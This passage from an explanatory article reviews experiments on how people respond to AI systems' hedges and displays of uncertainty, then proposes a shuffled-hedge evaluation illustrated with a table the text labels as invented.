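| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |

The first row shows how often people without the AI happened to reach the same answer as the AI. First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and improved accuracy compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, which could be due to chance.

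Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges contained no information about which answers were wrong. The hedges seem to have helped by reminding people to check. In the first-person group, people reported relying on their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. The group without AI, nearly all of whom searched, did best.

The benefit also depended on how often the AI was wrong. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong. If people reacted in the same way to a better system, random hedges would lower their overall accuracy once the system was right more than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 57%. These are rough estimates from an exploratory analysis of eight questions, but many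 current models exceed these thresholds on everyday questions.

When Kim and colleagues asked why the system had expressed uncertainty, 102 of the 186 people who had seen hedges said that it had been unable to answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. The hedges had been inserted at random, but these people inferred a cause for them, much as listeners do when an actress reads scripted stumbles. A few suspected that the system wanted to avoid blame or seem more human.

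### Whether people can use well-placed hedges

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 301 people could judge a model's answers from its explanations. Each person saw 40 questions with answers from one of three models and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The models' internal confidence, calculated from token probabilities, separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations managed only 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers without helping them tell which were right.

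In a second experiment, explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's estimates rose and fell with the wording, as they should. But because the wording was unrelated to the model's internal confidence, the AUROCs were 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with only a hedge, slightly lower than for ordinary explanations.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgements for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the models' actual accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than with ordinary explanations. This is good evidence that readers can use hedges that match the model's confidence. However, no participant saw only matched hedges, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond after learning that the hedges were reliable.

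The matched hedges did not help people answer the questions correctly. On the multiple-choice questions, participants saw the model's answer before giving their own, and they chose the same answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Participants could tell from a hedge that an answer was doubtful, but they mostly lacked the knowledge to replace it with a better one. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study could search for the answer, which is probably one reason their accuracy improved.

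Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, compared hedges placed using an answer key with hedges placed according to a model's own uncertainty. They showed 210 people recorded exchanges in which a person described puzzle pieces to an AI, which then placed them on a board. Most of the viewers could not see the board, so they had to judge from the AI's message whether it had chosen the right piece. When shown the AI's original messages, these viewers accepted 78% of wrong moves and could not distinguish correct moves from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50).

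More precise descriptions of the pieces helped, and adding hedges to the wrong moves helped more. With both, viewers accepted 36% of wrong moves and 74% of correct ones. But placing those hedges required knowing which moves were wrong, and that information isn't available when a model is in real use. For another group, the researchers added the same hedges where the model's reported uncertainty about which piece the person meant was highest. That measure identified errors only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55. When it led to a hedge on a correct move, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%.

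In both groups, viewers sensibly became less willing to accept the moves when they saw hedges. The groups differed in where the hedges appeared, so rewording them would not have solved the problem. However, the viewers only said what they would do, and they had nothing to lose by accepting a wrong move.

### Other languages and other displays

A hedge that works in English may not work in translation. Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese. Participants saw difficult geography questions in both English and their other language, with only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on Japanese replies more often than English ones at every level of expressed certainty, including weak hedges. They relied on 79% of Japanese replies that expressed strong certainty,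 compared with 66% of English ones.

Hedging is more common in Japanese, so readers may treat a hedge as ordinary politeness. GPT-4o's output reflected this pattern. When the prompt asked for confidence phrases, 59% of those it used in Japanese were weak. The extra hedges may not protect Japanese readers, who also discount them more.

Showing more detail about uncertainty can also backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Three groups saw, respectively, one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, and uncertain words shaded red. A control group saw no information about uncertainty.

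Shading made people agree with the model more often, perhaps because the unshaded words looked safe. The scores for reasoning steps did not increase agreement, but they led people to check less for themselves. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The displays used numbers and colours rather than hedges, but the results suggest that a warning can also reassure people about the parts it doesn't mark.

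Warren and colleagues tested several displays on 5,151 people, including confidence labels, percentages, cautious or confident wording, and sources. The displays had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy the answers seemed, but these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. Some interviewees had expected a low confidence rating to soften the disappointment of a wrong answer, but the experiment showed little sign of any such lasting benefit.

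### Whether a machine's "um" sounds like doubt

In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond to a hesitant speech agent. They recruited 61 people in Ireland to play an online game in which the participant and the agent, which used recordings of a synthetic voice, took turns describing pictures for each other to find. Of the 56 participants whose results were analysed, 30 heard the agent speak fluently and 26 heard it begin its descriptions with "uh" or "um".

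Before the game, both groups gave the agent similar ratings for competence and dependability. Afterwards, the fluent agent's ratings had fallen significantly, while the hesitant agent's had hardly changed. Hesitating therefore seems to have kept people's opinion of the agent from falling, though it did not improve it. There were no significant effects on how human or flexible the agent seemed. Jacka and colleagues suggest that the hesitations may have seemed natural in a game with ambiguous pictures.

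The researchers also tested whether the hesitations changed how participants spoke. Sometimes the grid contained a small bone and a larger one, and the participant had to describe the small one. The word "small" was helpful if the agent could see both bones, but unnecessary if only the participant could see the larger one. The researchers expected people to think more about what a hesitant agent could see, and so to leave out unnecessary words.

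Instead, participants seemed to use "small" more with the hesitant agent, but the 95% interval ranged from a very large increase to a small decrease, which is too wide to support a conclusion. Even if the increase was real, it could mean that participants considered the agent capable and took less care, or that they thought it was struggling and gave it extra help.

The competence ratings fit the idea that people heard the "um" as a manner of speaking rather than a sign of doubt, which might have lowered the ratings. But people can also think well of a speaker who admits doubt, and the questionnaire covered the agent in general. In experiments that Dinkar and colleagues reviewed, listeners judged particular answers from a synthetic voice, and filled pauses made those answers sound less certain. In the picture game, nobody had to decide whether a factual claim was true.

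Researchers could test whether people take a voice system's "um" as a sign of doubt by having one group hear a system that says it before some factual answers and another group hear a system that says it before nearly every answer. Both groups would estimate how likely each answer is to be correct. If people do take "um" as a sign of doubt, it should lower the first group's estimates. It should lower the second group's estimates less, because they can explain it as a habit, just as people discount hesitations from human speakers who have another reason to hesitate.

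### The shuffled-hedge test

An evaluator can separate general caution from real understanding by moving a model's hedges to different answers. None of the experiments above compared a model's original hedges, the same hedges shuffled and no hedges at all, but such a test would be simple to run:

1. Collect the model's normal answers, with their hedges, to questions that most readers can't answer themselves. Keep the usual proportion of wrong answers.
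2. Make two more versions of the set. In one, move the hedges between answers at random. In the other, remove them.
3. Assign each reader to one version at random, and shuffle the hedges afresh for each reader in the shuffled group.
4. Ask readers to accept each answer or mark it for checking, before they can look anything up. They gain a point for accepting a right answer, lose one for accepting a wrong answer, and get nothing for checking.
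5. Compare how often each group accepts right and wrong answers.

Each reader should see only one of the three versions because badly placed hedges can affect how readers treat later ones, as the game with the AI agent Marvin showed. Readers should decide before searching because Kim and colleagues' participants did better even with random hedges, probably by looking things up. Hedges should be moved only between answers to the same kind of question. Otherwise, a model that hedges more on medicine than on sport could pass even if its hedges don't distinguish one medical answer from another. Apart from the hedges, the three versions should differ as little as possible in length and wording.

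The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. In this example, the model gets 70 of 100 answers right, and it hedges 20% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Readers have only the hedges to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Each cell shows the percentage of right answers that readers accept, then the percentage of wrong answers they accept.

| How readers respond | Original hedges | Shuffled hedges | No hedges |
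|---|---|---|---|
| They accept hedged answers less often | 80 / 60 | 74 / 74 | 90 / 90 |
| They become warier of all answers | 74 / 74 | 74 / 74 | 90 / 90 |
| They ignore hedges | 90 / 90 | 90 / 90 | 90 / 90 |
| They find hedges reassuring | 83 / 89 | 85 / 85 | 80 / 80 |

In the first row, readers accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones with the original hedges than with the shuffled ones. The phrases are the same in both versions, so the improvement must come from where they appear. Hedges should produce this result if they are honest and readers understand them.

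In the second row, hedges make readers more cautious but no better at choosing which answers to accept. Researchers who compared only the first and last columns might report that hedges reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 90% to 74% and miss that acceptance of right answers fell just as much. The same pattern would appear if readers responded to each hedge but the model placed its hedges no better than chance. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator should check whether hedged answers are wrong more often and whether readers accept them less often.

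Readers in the third row may have learned to see hedges as politeness. Readers in the fourth row take a hedge as a sign that the model has been careful, so the original hedges lead them to accept wrong answers more often than right ones. Placing the hedges better would make this worse, because more of them would be on wrong answers.

Hedges can be informative without helping readers much. In the first row, readers would average 38 points with the original hedges, 30 with shuffled hedges and 36 with none. The original hedges add only two points over none because readers also rejected some right answers. If readers lost four points instead of one for each wrong answer they accepted, the averages would be −16, −37 and −45. Even shuffled hedges would then be better than none, since general caution helps when the penalty for mistakes is large. The evaluator should therefore base the penalty on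 how much harm a mistake would do in the model's actual use.

Readers can usually tell some right answers from wrong ones without hedges, so the evaluator should measure how much the difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers changes from one version to another. The test needs many questions as well as many readers, because a result based on eight questions may depend on which eight were chosen.

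A poor result could come from the model or the reader. If a model confidently names Sydney as Australia's capital and readers accept the answer, they have understood the model correctly, even though the answer is wrong. To find where information is lost, the evaluator can also ask readers how likely each answer is to be correct, then use AUROC to measure how well the model's internal confidence, its hedges and the readers' estimates each separate right answers from wrong ones. If the AUROCs were 0.75, 0.72 and 0.60, the hedges would convey most of what the model's confidence reveals about its accuracy, but readers would miss much of it, so the evaluator should work on the wording or on explaining it to readers. If they were 0.75, 0.60 and 0.59, readers would be using nearly all the information in the hedges, and the developer would need to retrain the model to place them better.
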